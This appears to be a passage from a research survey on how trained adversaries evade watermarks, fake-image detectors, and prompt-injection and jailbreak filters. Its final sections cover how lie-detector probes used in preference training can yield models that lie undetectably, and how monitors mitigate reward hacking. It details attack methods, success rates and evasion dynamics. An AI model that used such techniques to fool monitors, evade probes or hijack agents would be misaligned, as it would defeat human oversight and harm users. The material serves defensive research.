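Many designers claim only that their watermarks withstand word edits and ordinary paraphrasing, and some watermarks are weak even against these. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), an off-the-shelf 7-billion-parameter paraphraser cut detection to 35% on one model and 57% on another. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes a watermark trained to survive attacks, but lists learned attacks among those it did not explore.

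Making the watermark stronger costs more than it gains. Diaa and colleagues doubled the bias toward green tokens, which lowered the quality score of the watermarked text from 0.95 to 0.71. The trained paraphraser's miss rate only went from 97% to 96%. (Their table appears to have its evasion and quality labels swapped, since it would otherwise show untouched watermarked text evading detection 95% of the time.)

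*Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies watermarks that come from an instruction in the prompt, such as to favor words that begin with certain letters. This lets people other than the model's provider use them. The instructions were chosen so that their signal should survive editing, which is easier than surviving a trained paraphraser. This kind of watermark may work best when nobody expects it, because people who don't suspect a watermark have little reason to remove it. ICML used a similar method in 2026 to catch reviewers who relied on AI, and identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total.

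Another approach is to train the watermark and its detector together. *Learning to watermark LLM-Generated Text Via Reinforcement Learning* does this and reports that the pair can adapt to new attacks. Because the detector's weights are learned, an attacker could no longer copy it exactly from a description. An attacker who trained against a surrogate would again depend on how well the evasion transfers to the real detector.

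The most encouraging result for defenders is in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani, 2026), which keeps the green-list watermark and changes only the detector. Paraphrasing removes green tokens unevenly, so the detector looks for passages where many remain. It also paraphrases the text again and checks how stable the pattern is. After eight rounds of paraphrasing by ordinary language models, the detector had an AUROC of 0.91 on texts of 1,500 tokens, while Binoculars and RADAR, which don't look for the watermark, scored between 0.41 and 0.44.

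An AUROC of that size doesn't guarantee many detections at a strict false-positive rate, and none of these paraphrasers had been trained to remove watermarks. An attacker could train one against the new detector, since its design is public too. But a provider can run an improved detector on texts published years earlier, and training a new paraphraser doesn't protect those texts.

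## Image generators rewarded for fooling fake-image detectors

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RealGen*, trained an image generator to fool fake-image detectors in order to make its pictures look more like photographs. They started from FLUX.1-dev, an openly available generator that tends to show people with overly smooth, oily skin. Developers usually correct such faults with a reward learned from human preferences, but people often prefer an attractive picture to a realistic one, so a candid snapshot may score badly. Ye and colleagues also note that one popular reward model gives higher scores to reddish images and another to purple ones. Having people select a large collection of realistic pictures works better but costs more, while a fake-image detector scores realism directly without that cost.

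### How RealGen combined two detectors

The reward has three parts. Forensic-Chat, a vision-language model specialized in spotting fakes, checks for visible flaws such as greasy skin, malformed hands and unnatural background blur. Its score is the probability it assigns to the answer "real" rather than "fake". OmniAID, a classifier, responds to traces that people can't see, such as abnormal noise patterns. The third score measures how well the picture matches the prompt, since the generator could otherwise raise its reward by producing pictures that pass the detectors but don't match the prompt.

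The training software applies GRPO's usual normalization to each of the three scores separately, then adds the results. The two detector scores together outweigh the prompt score, so an image that is one standard deviation better than average at fooling both detectors still gets an above-average total if its match to the prompt is 1.5 standard deviations worse than average.

Ye and colleagues trained two models in turn. The first was a prompt writer, a 4-billion-parameter language model that expands a short request into a detailed description. The detectors scored the pictures that the image generator made from each rewritten prompt, and the prompt writer learned to add scenic detail, mention imperfections and append phrases such as "shot on iPhone". This stage doesn't change the generator, so someone could try it on a commercial service that accepts only prompts.

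Ye and colleagues then froze the prompt writer and trained the generator through a LoRA adapter. The generator makes a picture by removing random noise in steps, and GRPO needs some randomness in those steps to get different pictures from the same prompt. Earlier methods often produced noisy, blurry pictures during training, which misled detectors that hadn't been trained on such pictures. To avoid this, the team confined the randomness to a few consecutive steps and had the generator finish every picture properly. The reinforcement learning took about 230 training steps on eight H200 data-center GPUs.

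### How the pictures scored

The test used captions of 1,000 real photographs as prompts. The three detectors' scores are the average probability, in percent, that a picture is real. GPT-5 scored the pictures using instructions that focused on common problem areas. For the last row, GPT-5 compared a generated picture with a real photograph for the same prompt and chose the more realistic one.

| Judge | Used in training | FLUX.1-dev | RealGen | RealGen with prompt writer |
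|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat | Yes | 40.9 | 70.6 | 80.8 |
| OmniAID | Yes | 21.3 | 37.9 | 47.2 |
| Effort | No | 14.9 | 31.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5, single pictures | No | 43.0 | 92.8 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5, win rate against photographs | No | 12.6 | 43.4 | 50.2 |

RealGen's score on Effort, which detects hidden traces and wasn't used in training, more than doubled. Without the prompt writer, the score rose 17 points, about as much as on OmniAID, the training detector more similar to Effort, so RealGen doesn't seem to have learned only OmniAID's quirks. But Effort still rated the average picture as more likely fake than real.

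One can't calculate a detector's miss rate from its average score. If Effort's scores were mostly close to 0 or 100, an average of 38 would mean it flagged about three pictures in five. If many were near 50, the share could be quite different, and with a threshold of 50 the average guarantees only that it flagged at least 23%. Ye and colleagues also don't report detector scores for the real photographs, so one can't calculate an AUROC.

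The missing scores matter particularly for Effort. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, tested an off-the-shelf version on recent generated pictures and closely matched photographs, and measured an AUROC of only 0.55. If Effort also tends to rate real photographs as fake, its low scores for RealGen reflect that tendency and would be little use for catching fakes.

When RealGen used its prompt writer, GPT-5 chose its picture over the photograph half the time, as expected if GPT-5 couldn't tell them apart. A specialist detector might still do so, since pictures that look real to one detector can have obvious traces that another picks up. OpenAI's generator, GPT-Image-1, scored 75.6 on the detector Forensic-Chat, higher than RealGen without its prompt writer, but only 5.7 on another detector, Effort.

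The choice of reward made a large difference. When Ye and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on two human-preference scores instead, its Effort score fell slightly, to 12.8 and 11.5. But a generator can also become harder to detect without a detector in its training. SRPO, a version of FLUX.1-dev tuned on human preferences with more attention to realism, scored 24.7 on Effort. It scored 40.1 on OmniAID, higher than RealGen without its prompt writer, even though RealGen had trained on that detector.

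Evading text detectors often made the writing worse, but RealGen without its prompt writer matched or slightly beat the original model on nearly every measure of human preference and prompt match. Adding the prompt writer lowered the preference scores, perhaps because polished pictures score higher than snapshots. Image quality probably held up better because fake-image detectors partly look for defects that customers also dislike, such as extra fingers, while few readers mind the slightly predictable wording that text detectors look for.

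### Where a fixed detector falls short

*PortraitGen* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a project with Tencent's WeChat, retrained RealGen's method on portraits and found that it still produced distorted limbs. On the paper's scale from 0 to 2, the method's content score, which penalizes AI artifacts, rose from 0.63 to 0.73, while its clarity score fell from 0.96 to 0.87.

The researchers built their own detector. Three generators each made counterparts to about 10,000 real portraits, and a vision-language model was trained to pick the more artificial picture in each pair. Its accuracy was about 96%, up from about half before this training. During reinforcement learning, a picture received a higher reward the more often the detector judged it less artificial than others in its group, and a second reward model graded general quality.

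Training with these two reward models alone lowered the content score to 0.51, below that of the untrained generator. Li and colleagues attribute this to groups of nearly identical pictures, whose scores barely differ, so the generator learns little from them except how to exploit the reward models. Adding one real photograph to each group of 12 raised the score to 0.97. To learn from a photograph it hadn't made, the generator had to run backwards to find the noise and steps that would have produced it. Training could then make those steps more likely. However, the content score comes from one of the reward models used in training, so it doesn't show how well PortraitGen would fool an outside detector.

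### Retraining the detector alongside the generator

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-GRPO, a method that updates the reward model during training. It trains the generator and reward model against each other, as in a generative adversarial network, but uses GRPO for the generator. The developer supplies good-quality reference images. When the generated images score higher on average than the references, the method treats this as a sign of exploitation and retrains the reward model to score the references high and the generated images low.

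The loss function shows why this limits exploitation. Suppose a certain kind of picture makes up a share p of the references and a share q of the generator's output. Retraining on equal numbers of both tries to maximize

p log R + q log(1 − R)

where R is the score for that kind of picture. The best value is R = p/(p + q). If the original reward model overrates garish colors, the generator will use them more and more. Once they appear in 60% of its pictures but only 2% of the references, a fully retrained reward model scores them 0.02/0.62, or about 0.03, and the generator has to give them up. It can't gain from any such imbalance for long, because the score is the same everywhere only when p equals q for every kind of picture.

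In practice, Mao and colleagues retrain only part of the reward model, so it falls short of this ideal. Starting from PickScore, a model of human preferences, they raised Stable Diffusion 3's PickScore from 21.70 to 22.78, almost matching the 22.82 reached by training against a fixed PickScore. Human evaluators preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality to that of the fixed-reward version in 70% of comparisons. A KL penalty also restrains exploitation, but the score reached only 21.84 with it. Mao and colleagues found the penalty hard to set because a strong one held back improvement and a weak one didn't prevent exploitation.

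They also tried a small classifier built on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, as the moving detector. About 200 reference pictures worked as well as the full set by their measure of similarity. So a developer may not need a published fake-image detector or a large collection of photographs to start this kind of training.

Adv-GRPO mainly used reference pictures from another generator, Qwen-Image, so it isn't direct evidence of evading fake-image detection. As its detector was retrained, it learned to tell Stable Diffusion 3's pictures from Qwen-Image's, and Stable Diffusion 3 learned to produce pictures more like Qwen-Image's. With photographs as references, the same method would train the generator to remove every difference that a fake-image detector could use. Retraining a detector inside the developer's own training loop would then produce a generator that evades detection better,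 with fewer flaws left for other detectors to find.

Defenders can also use this kind of training to improve their detectors. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for Stable Diffusion to fool a detector, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original pictures, and then retrained the detector on the results. Across seven benchmarks, the average of its accuracy on real and fake pictures rose from 63.5% to 78.1% for a simple detector and from 87.4% to 93.9% for a stronger one. For the simple detector, second and third rounds added only 1.3 and 0.7 percentage points.

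Cao and colleagues found that the hard pictures produced with three different detectors largely overlapped. This suggests that detectors share weaknesses, which would help explain why RealGen also raised its score on Effort. The improvement was uneven. The stronger detector's accuracy on pictures from FLUX, the family RealGen is based on, rose from 49% to only 67%. The benchmarks contain existing pictures, so the gains don't show how well the improved detector would withstand a generator trained against it.

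### Detectors in ordinary product development

Companies were already using similar rewards when RealGen appeared. Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, included an AI-image detector among the rewards for its openly released generator, according to the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025). The GRPO stage was a small part of the work of building the generator, taking 300 steps compared with 1.4 million for pretraining. *Z-Image* (2025) describes a reward model that rates how AI-generated a picture looks, how attractive it is and how well it follows instructions. *WeLM-Image* (2026) lists visual naturalness as one of four rewards. Because developers combine these scores with others, it is hard to tell how much the detector contributes to the finished product.

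Meituan also used a detector to remove AI pictures from its training data, after finding that even a small share of them could give the generator's output a plastic or greasy texture. If generators learn to pass such detectors, developers will be less able to keep AI pictures out of their own training data.

A developer without a suitable detector can improvise one. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the usual image rewards did little to suppress artifacts. The researchers asked an ordinary vision-language model whether a picture contained unrealistic artifacts, refined the question using a limited number of labeled examples, and used the probability of "no" as an additional reward. Keeping specialist detectors unpublished therefore wouldn't stop developers from training away visible flaws. It might do more to preserve hidden traces, which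 customers don't notice and a general-purpose model is less likely to detect.

Some evidence suggests that newer generators are harder to detect, but there is no evidence that detector rewards are the cause. Gushchin and colleagues studied 42 generators and found that Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo, the fast version of Z-Image, were among the hardest to detect. Z-Image-Turbo was also harder to detect than FLUX.1-dev. The researchers warn that their comparisons can't separate the effects of architecture, training and the choice of pictures.

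Cao and colleagues found that most of the detectors they tested did well on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but much worse on Realistic-Vision, a version of it fine-tuned on high-quality data, even with the same prompts and settings. Greater realism can evidently make images harder to detect even when the developer doesn't use a detector as a reward.

Operators may also miss fakes because their detector's threshold no longer suits the pictures. In Gushchin and colleagues' tests, one detector had an AUROC of about 0.92 on SRPO's pictures but flagged only 35% of them as fake at its default threshold.

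Developers of video generators seem to rely more on other rewards. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) emphasizes models of human preference and describes reward exploitation as especially pronounced in video. *Human detectors are surprisingly powerful reward models* (2026) is closer to RealGen. It uses GRPO to reward natural human bodies and movement, but its detectors are built to detect people rather than fakes. Such training could still remove the extra limbs and impossible movements that help detectors identify fake videos.

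This kind of product development could damage a published image detector as much as a deliberate attack, without any queries that might warn the detector's owner. The owner can still watch for a decline by testing the detector on pictures from each major new generator and on a fixed set of real photographs. An unpublished detector based on different features would add another check, though RealGen's higher score on Effort suggests that leaving a detector out of training doesn't fully protect it.

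## Trained attackers against prompt-injection and jailbreak filters

The filters that protect AI assistants mostly check what a model is about to read, whereas detectors of AI text and fake images check what a model has produced. These filters look for two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get help that the developer has trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in an email, web page or file so that a model working for someone else will follow them. Prompt injection is most dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning it can take actions such as sending messages or moving money.

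An operator can use a filter to check the text going into the model, the model's answer, or both. When the filter flags something, the system typically returns a standard refusal. An attacker therefore has to write something that the filter misses and the model still obeys. Having to keep the attack effective limits the attacker much as having to keep prose readable limits someone trying to evade a text detector.

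### Twelve defenses retested

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, retested 12 published defenses. The developers of most of these defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically tested against fixed lists of known attacks, or against automated attacks that were weak or not designed for the specific defense. The team adapted its attacks to each defense, and against most of the defenses these attacks succeeded in over 90% of test cases.

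The researchers relied mainly on two automated methods. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes an attack, receives the defended system's response and a score, and tries again. The GRPO algorithm then updates the attacking model's weights. The search attack also uses a language model that proposes attacks and receives feedback, but its weights stay fixed. Instead, a program stores the best attempts and prompts the model to improve on them.

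| Defense | Type | Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Added to the prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Spotlighting | Added to the prompt | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Added to the prompt | Search | 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trained into the model | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trained into the model | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trained into the model | Search | 96% |
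| PromptGuard | Stand-alone filter | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Stand-alone filter | Search | 90% |
| Protect AI | Stand-alone filter | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Stand-alone filter | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret test | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MELON | Secret test | Search | 89% |

In the search results, the protected model is Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a modified Llama model. The researchers picked the method they expected to work best against each defense and used several benchmarks, so the table doesn't rank the defenses or the methods.

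Most of the defenses that the reinforcement-learning attacker beat were trained into the model or added to its prompt. The only detector it beat was Data Sentinel, which runs a secret test on incoming text. Search beat all four stand-alone filters. The only jailbreak defenses tested were RPO and Circuit Breakers, and neither is a filter, so these results don't cover the classifiers that AI companies use to guard their most capable models against jailbreaks.

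### What the four filters added

Nasr and colleagues tested the filters on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, calendars and travel bookings. The search could make up to 800 queries per case and had access to each filter's confidence score as well as its flag. The figures below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those in the last column.

| Filter | Standard fixed attack | Search | Median queries to first success | Tasks completed with no attack | Search, with GPT-5 Mini |
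|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |

The search succeeds in a case if any of up to 800 attempts passes the filter and makes the agent carry out the attacker's task, so these success rates aren't miss rates. A filter could flag 99% of attempts and still fail in every case, although the flagged attempts might alert an operator who was looking for them.

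The filters did make attacks harder, though to different degrees. PIGuard raised the attacker's median number of queries from 13 to 46 and stopped the search completely in 29% of cases. But the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks behind it, compared with 74% without a filter. PromptGuard hardly affected either attacks or ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even this limited resistance if operators adjusted them to an acceptable false-positive rate.

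The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of filter. With no filter, the attacker succeeded in three quarters of cases against GPT-5 Mini and in every case against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figures for Protect AI's filter cover a different set of cases, because the researchers left out those in which the filter happened to remove the information the attacker wanted. The 81% success rate against GPT-5 Mini behind that filter therefore doesn't mean that the filter helped the attacker.

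Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and block some unskilled attackers. Their results support this for PIGuard, which stopped AgentDojo's standard attack every time, and partly for Protect AI. But PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced that attack's success rate with Gemini 2.5 Pro. An operator who wants a filter to block unskilled attackers should therefore test it against well-known attacks first.

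### People against the search

The researchers also ran an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. The contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios, each pairing a model with a defense. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them.

The comparison favors the participants because it pools the results of hundreds of people but includes only one search run per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and its results varied a lot between runs, so several independent runs would probably have narrowed the gap.

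The contest's success rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary attempt succeeds. For five of the six models tested with PromptGuard, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter than without it. This is probably because the participants differed in skill and effort from one challenge to the next, since the filter is very unlikely to have helped them.

Kahn (2026) reported in October that Gray Swan, an AI security company, had relaunched its red teaming contest, with $300,000 in prize money for new ways to jailbreak leading companies' models.

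### Whether training is the main threat

The results for the four filters are evidence against treating training pipelines as the main threat. The search updated no weights, so restricting access to training software wouldn't have protected any of these filters. Successful attacks took a median of 21 to 46 queries with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the four filters are openly available, so an attacker can run a copy and test attacks without a query limit.

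But Nasr and colleagues didn't try reinforcement learning on the four filters, so they didn't show that search works better. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning worked better than search against Meta SecAlign. They used a modified form of GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter attacker on 100 examples, then tested it on 13 benchmarks.

| Attacker | Average success rate for a single attempt |
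|---|---|
| Three search methods | 11% to 21% |
| Standard GRPO | 5% |
| RL-Hammer, an earlier trained attacker | 48% |
| PISmith | 87% |

PISmith also sent the target fewer queries in total than the search methods. The gap may partly reflect weak searches, since the search by Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against a larger version of Meta SecAlign on a different benchmark. Standard GRPO's poor result suggests that an off-the-shelf training tool may not be enough to break a strong defense.

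Yin and colleagues then tested PISmith against seven other defenses, including PIGuard, PromptGuard and Data Sentinel. None was both hard to beat and harmless to ordinary work. Trained attackers therefore threaten stand-alone filters too, but a defender who guards only against them will miss a simpler attack that also works.

Like a text evader, a trained attacker doesn't need feedback on each new case. It often succeeds on the first attempt, which matters when the target is a stranger's agent and a failed attempt might expose the attacker.

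Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power, so the results don't show how much is needed to break each defense. The researchers also left out agents that plan all their actions before reading any outside material, because the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen cases. Planning ahead suits only some tasks, but it protects the agent even when an attack goes unrecognized.

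### OpenAI's attacker for its browser agent

Developers use the same training methods to find weaknesses before outsiders do, a practice known as automated red-teaming. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained with reinforcement learning against the agent in the company's web browser. The attacker could test each attack in a simulator before committing to it and see the agent's full reasoning and actions. OpenAI hides this reasoning from the public, which gave its attacker an advantage over outsiders.

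The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in external reports. Some involved steering the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

OpenAI retrained the agent on the new attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it. All users of the browser had the retrained model by the time OpenAI published its account in December 2025. OpenAI didn't give the attacks' success rates before or after the fix, or say how long the fix took. It expects prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

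### GPT-Red and the models trained against it

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained alongside the models it was attacking. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defending models earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

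Training the attacker and defender together addresses one of the criticisms by Nasr and colleagues, who argue that a model trained on a fixed set of attacks learns to resist only those. Wallace and colleagues found that defenders became more robust, and sooner, when the attacker was also learning. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others.

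Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. These are average success rates. In the earlier contest, people broke every scenario, but a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it. GPT-Red could also practice on the target before submitting an attack. GPT-5.5, which lacks GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as people when it couldn't practice. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't try.

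OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When the contest scenarios were repeated, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against the new model. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people wrote for the original contest. It did less well on the strongest attacks and on types of task that OpenAI had held back from training. In those tests, it resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary abilities.

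How quickly a fix followed depended on what the attacker had found:

| Finding | Made public | State of the fix at that time |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the browser agent | December 2025 | All users had a retrained model |
| A new class of attack from an early version of GPT-Red | July 2026 | Success had fallen from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to under 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Control of an office vending machine run by an AI agent | July 2026 | New safeguards were in testing |
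| Injections that copy themselves between simulated agents | September 2026 | OpenAI planned to train future models against them |

The last entry comes from *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). None of these accounts gives the time from discovery to fix. The closest figure compares model releases. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol failed on its hardest test of direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message, one-sixth as often as its best production model from four months earlier.

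*PIPETTE* (2026) describes combining automated red-teaming with retraining as common practice in industry, but more attacks don't always make a better defense. Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more automated attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times. Wallace and colleagues saw a similar problem in early trials, when an attacker facing a single defender settled on a narrow range of attacks. They trained GPT-Red against many defenders to avoid this.

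### Outside attackers after the retraining

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested two other versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, in September 2026. They again used PISmith with a 4-billion-parameter attacker, which saw only the target's responses. When they trained it directly against either version, it never succeeded, so it had no successful attacks to learn from. A strong enough defense can therefore keep an attacker trained this way from learning at all.

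Training the attacker on less robust models first overcame the protection. The attacker then succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. The intermediate models had to be well chosen, because skipping one left the success rate against Terra at 1.6%. The attacker trained on Terra also succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, a newer model not used in its training.

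Single attempts succeeded against Terra 18.3% of the time, well above the 4% that OpenAI reports for GPT-Red against GPT-5.6. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks differ and the model versions may too. Still, a developer can't assume that a model trained to resist the developer's own attacker will resist someone else's equally well. The researchers tested the models in simulated environments, and finished products may have further safeguards.

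The attacker trained on Terra transferred to all six other models tested. Its success rate within ten attempts ranged from 21.8% against Gemini 3.6 Flash to 95.4% against a version of DeepSeek V4. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) had described trained attackers as often transferring poorly to other models.

A model update didn't necessarily make the attacker much less effective. After further training against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, the attacker succeeded in 82.3% of cases within ten attempts. Meta then released Muse Spark 1.3 and reported that it resisted prompt injection better. Without any more training, the same attacker still succeeded in 73.9% of cases.

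## A lie detector placed inside preference training

Training a model with a lie detector may produce an honest model or one whose lies the detector misses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests which of these happens and what the outcome depends on.

### How the detector influenced the labels

In the study's scenario, a company has two kinds of labelers. Low-cost labelers can't tell when an answer is false and tend to prefer a pleasing lie to an awkward truth. High-cost labelers recognize and reject lies, but the company can't afford to have them read everything. It therefore trains a lie detector on a small set of checked answers and sends the high-cost labelers only the answers the detector flags.

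Cundy and Gleave used language models to write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example contains background facts given to an AI assistant, a question, a truthful answer and a lie. In one, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users, the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the lie is that nothing has. An answer counts as a lie only if the background facts directly contradict it.

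The detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally. The researchers trained it on 5% of the dataset and simulated the labelers' choices on the rest. They valued an undetected lie at 2 points, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1, and used the Bradley–Terry model to convert these values into the probability of each choice. An undetected lie was therefore chosen over the truth 73% of the time. By the same formula, a detected lie should be chosen over the truth 12% of the time, but the reported figure is 5%.

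The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on these labels with either DPO or GRPO. GRPO used scores from a reward model trained on the labels. To measure honesty separately from the detector, the researchers had GPT-4o judge whether the trained models' answers to new questions were lies. GPT-4o agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

### When training produced honesty

Before training, Llama lied in 22% of its answers, typically when the background described outsiders forcing the assistant to lie or when the lie was harmless. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions.

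| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught during labeling | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying jumped to more than 85% of the trained model's answers when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. The study gives various values for this threshold, between 60% and 75%. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the detector got worse but stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates, close to the original model's 22%. DPO therefore mostly avoided making the model worse, while GRPO clearly improved it when the detector was very good.

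### Why accuracy, the KL penalty and exploration matter

If a model lied without regard to the detector, its lies would earn an average of 2 − 3d points, where d is the share the detector catches. Telling the truth earns 1 point, so such lies would earn less than the truth whenever d is above one third. GRPO produced models that habitually lied even at detection rates much higher than one third, so it must have favored lies that the detector tends to miss.

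The formula for the trained model's probabilities shows how this can happen. Let Δ be the amount by which the reward model scores an undetected lie above the truth. Then

odds of an undetected lie after training = odds before training × e^(Δ/β)

where the odds are relative to truthful answers. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, so this gives the direction of each effect better than its exact size.

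A more accurate detector leaves fewer undetected lies to begin with. It also lowers Δ, because the reward model sees too few undetected lies to learn how they differ from detected ones. If it can't distinguish the two at all, it gives every lie the same score. With a detector that catches 90% of lies, that score is about 1.5 points below the score for a truthful answer. Δ is then negative, and training makes lies rarer.

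Cundy and Gleave found some support for this in a more powerful reward model, which recognized 55% of undetected lies when the detector caught 70% of all lies, but only 35% when it caught 88%. They doubted that such a modest difference could explain why lying rose from about 25% to 90% of answers. The exponential may help explain it, because at their default β of 0.1, raising Δ by 0.3 multiplies the odds of lying by 20, enough to go from 25% to 87%.

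β sets the strength of the KL penalty, which can only preserve honesty that the reference model already has. If the reference model writes one undetected lie for every 20 truthful answers and Δ is 0.2, then after training, undetected lies make up 12% of the two combined at β = 0.2, 27% at 0.1 and 73% at 0.05. In the experiment with a detector that caught about 68% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies at β below 0.05, and strengthening the penalty brought lying down toward zero. With a detector that caught 91%, β mattered much less, as one would expect if Δ was close to zero or negative.

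Exploration determines whether training gets close to the formula's result. GRPO had the model write eight answers to each question and scored them all, so a rare lie with a high score could quickly become common. DPO used a fixed list of answers written by other models. From that list, the model could learn how often labelers preferred lies, but it had little chance to learn which lies the detector missed.

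This doesn't make DPO safe in general, since Nicks and colleagues used it to evade text detectors. They paired samples of the model's own writing and used the detector to label every pair. In DolusChat, the clearest difference between the two answers in a pair was that only one was true. A developer who repeatedly collected new answers from the model and ran DPO on them would probably lose some of the protection.

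In a typical setup, half of 120,000 answers are lies, and a detector that catches 80% of them with a 1% false-positive rate sends 48,600 answers to the high-cost labelers for review. If they reviewed that many answers chosen at random, lying would still earn less reward than telling the truth. Cundy and Gleave expect the detector to have a clear advantage over random checks when lies are rarer. They also tried trusting the detector's flags without any review. This worked about as well with detectors that caught 80% to 90% of lies, but early results showed more lying with detectors that caught over 90%, where false alarms became common.

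### Designs that improved behavior in later experiments

Training changes a model's activations, so a probe that was accurate at the start may become unreliable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) refits the probes after every update to the model. It trains Qwen3-14B with a penalty on activations that the probes classify as dishonest, plus a KL penalty. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several per layer, measured on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its stated beliefs. The model's general abilities did not decline.

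The same researchers compared fixed and refitted probes in experiments on harmful requests. With fixed probes, the penalty fell to zero but the models still complied with many requests. Refitting made harmful answers much rarer, but the models explicitly refused at most 1% of the time. They more often changed the subject, gave useless instructions or produced garbled text. A probe can penalize a harmful answer without specifying what the model should say instead. The honesty experiment avoided this problem, and the model's answers stayed coherent.

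A detector's accuracy before training can be a poor guide to how well it will work. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Each experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and was repeated ten times. On coding tasks, simulated monitors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Random errors don't consistently favor any kind of bad answer, so training doesn't reinforce one. The 70% turning point in the lie-detector study therefore can't serve as a general safety threshold.

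Wong and colleagues then combined several improvements. They lowered the monitor's threshold so it caught more bad answers, replaced some hard tasks with easier ones, and used a more capable language model as the judge. With probes, they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them.

One test used medical questions with a reward that favored agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. Both the improved judge and the improved probe reduced this behavior to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. In another test, the reward encouraged biographies with many facts at the expense of accuracy. The judge stopped the model from learning to invent more facts, but the probe helped only slightly.

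On the coding problems, using easier tasks reduced the share of training runs that ended in cheating from 100% to 60%, even without a monitor. When the original model can solve more of the tasks, its honest answers earn high rewards more often, so training reinforces them more.

### Whether a detector used in training can still serve as a check

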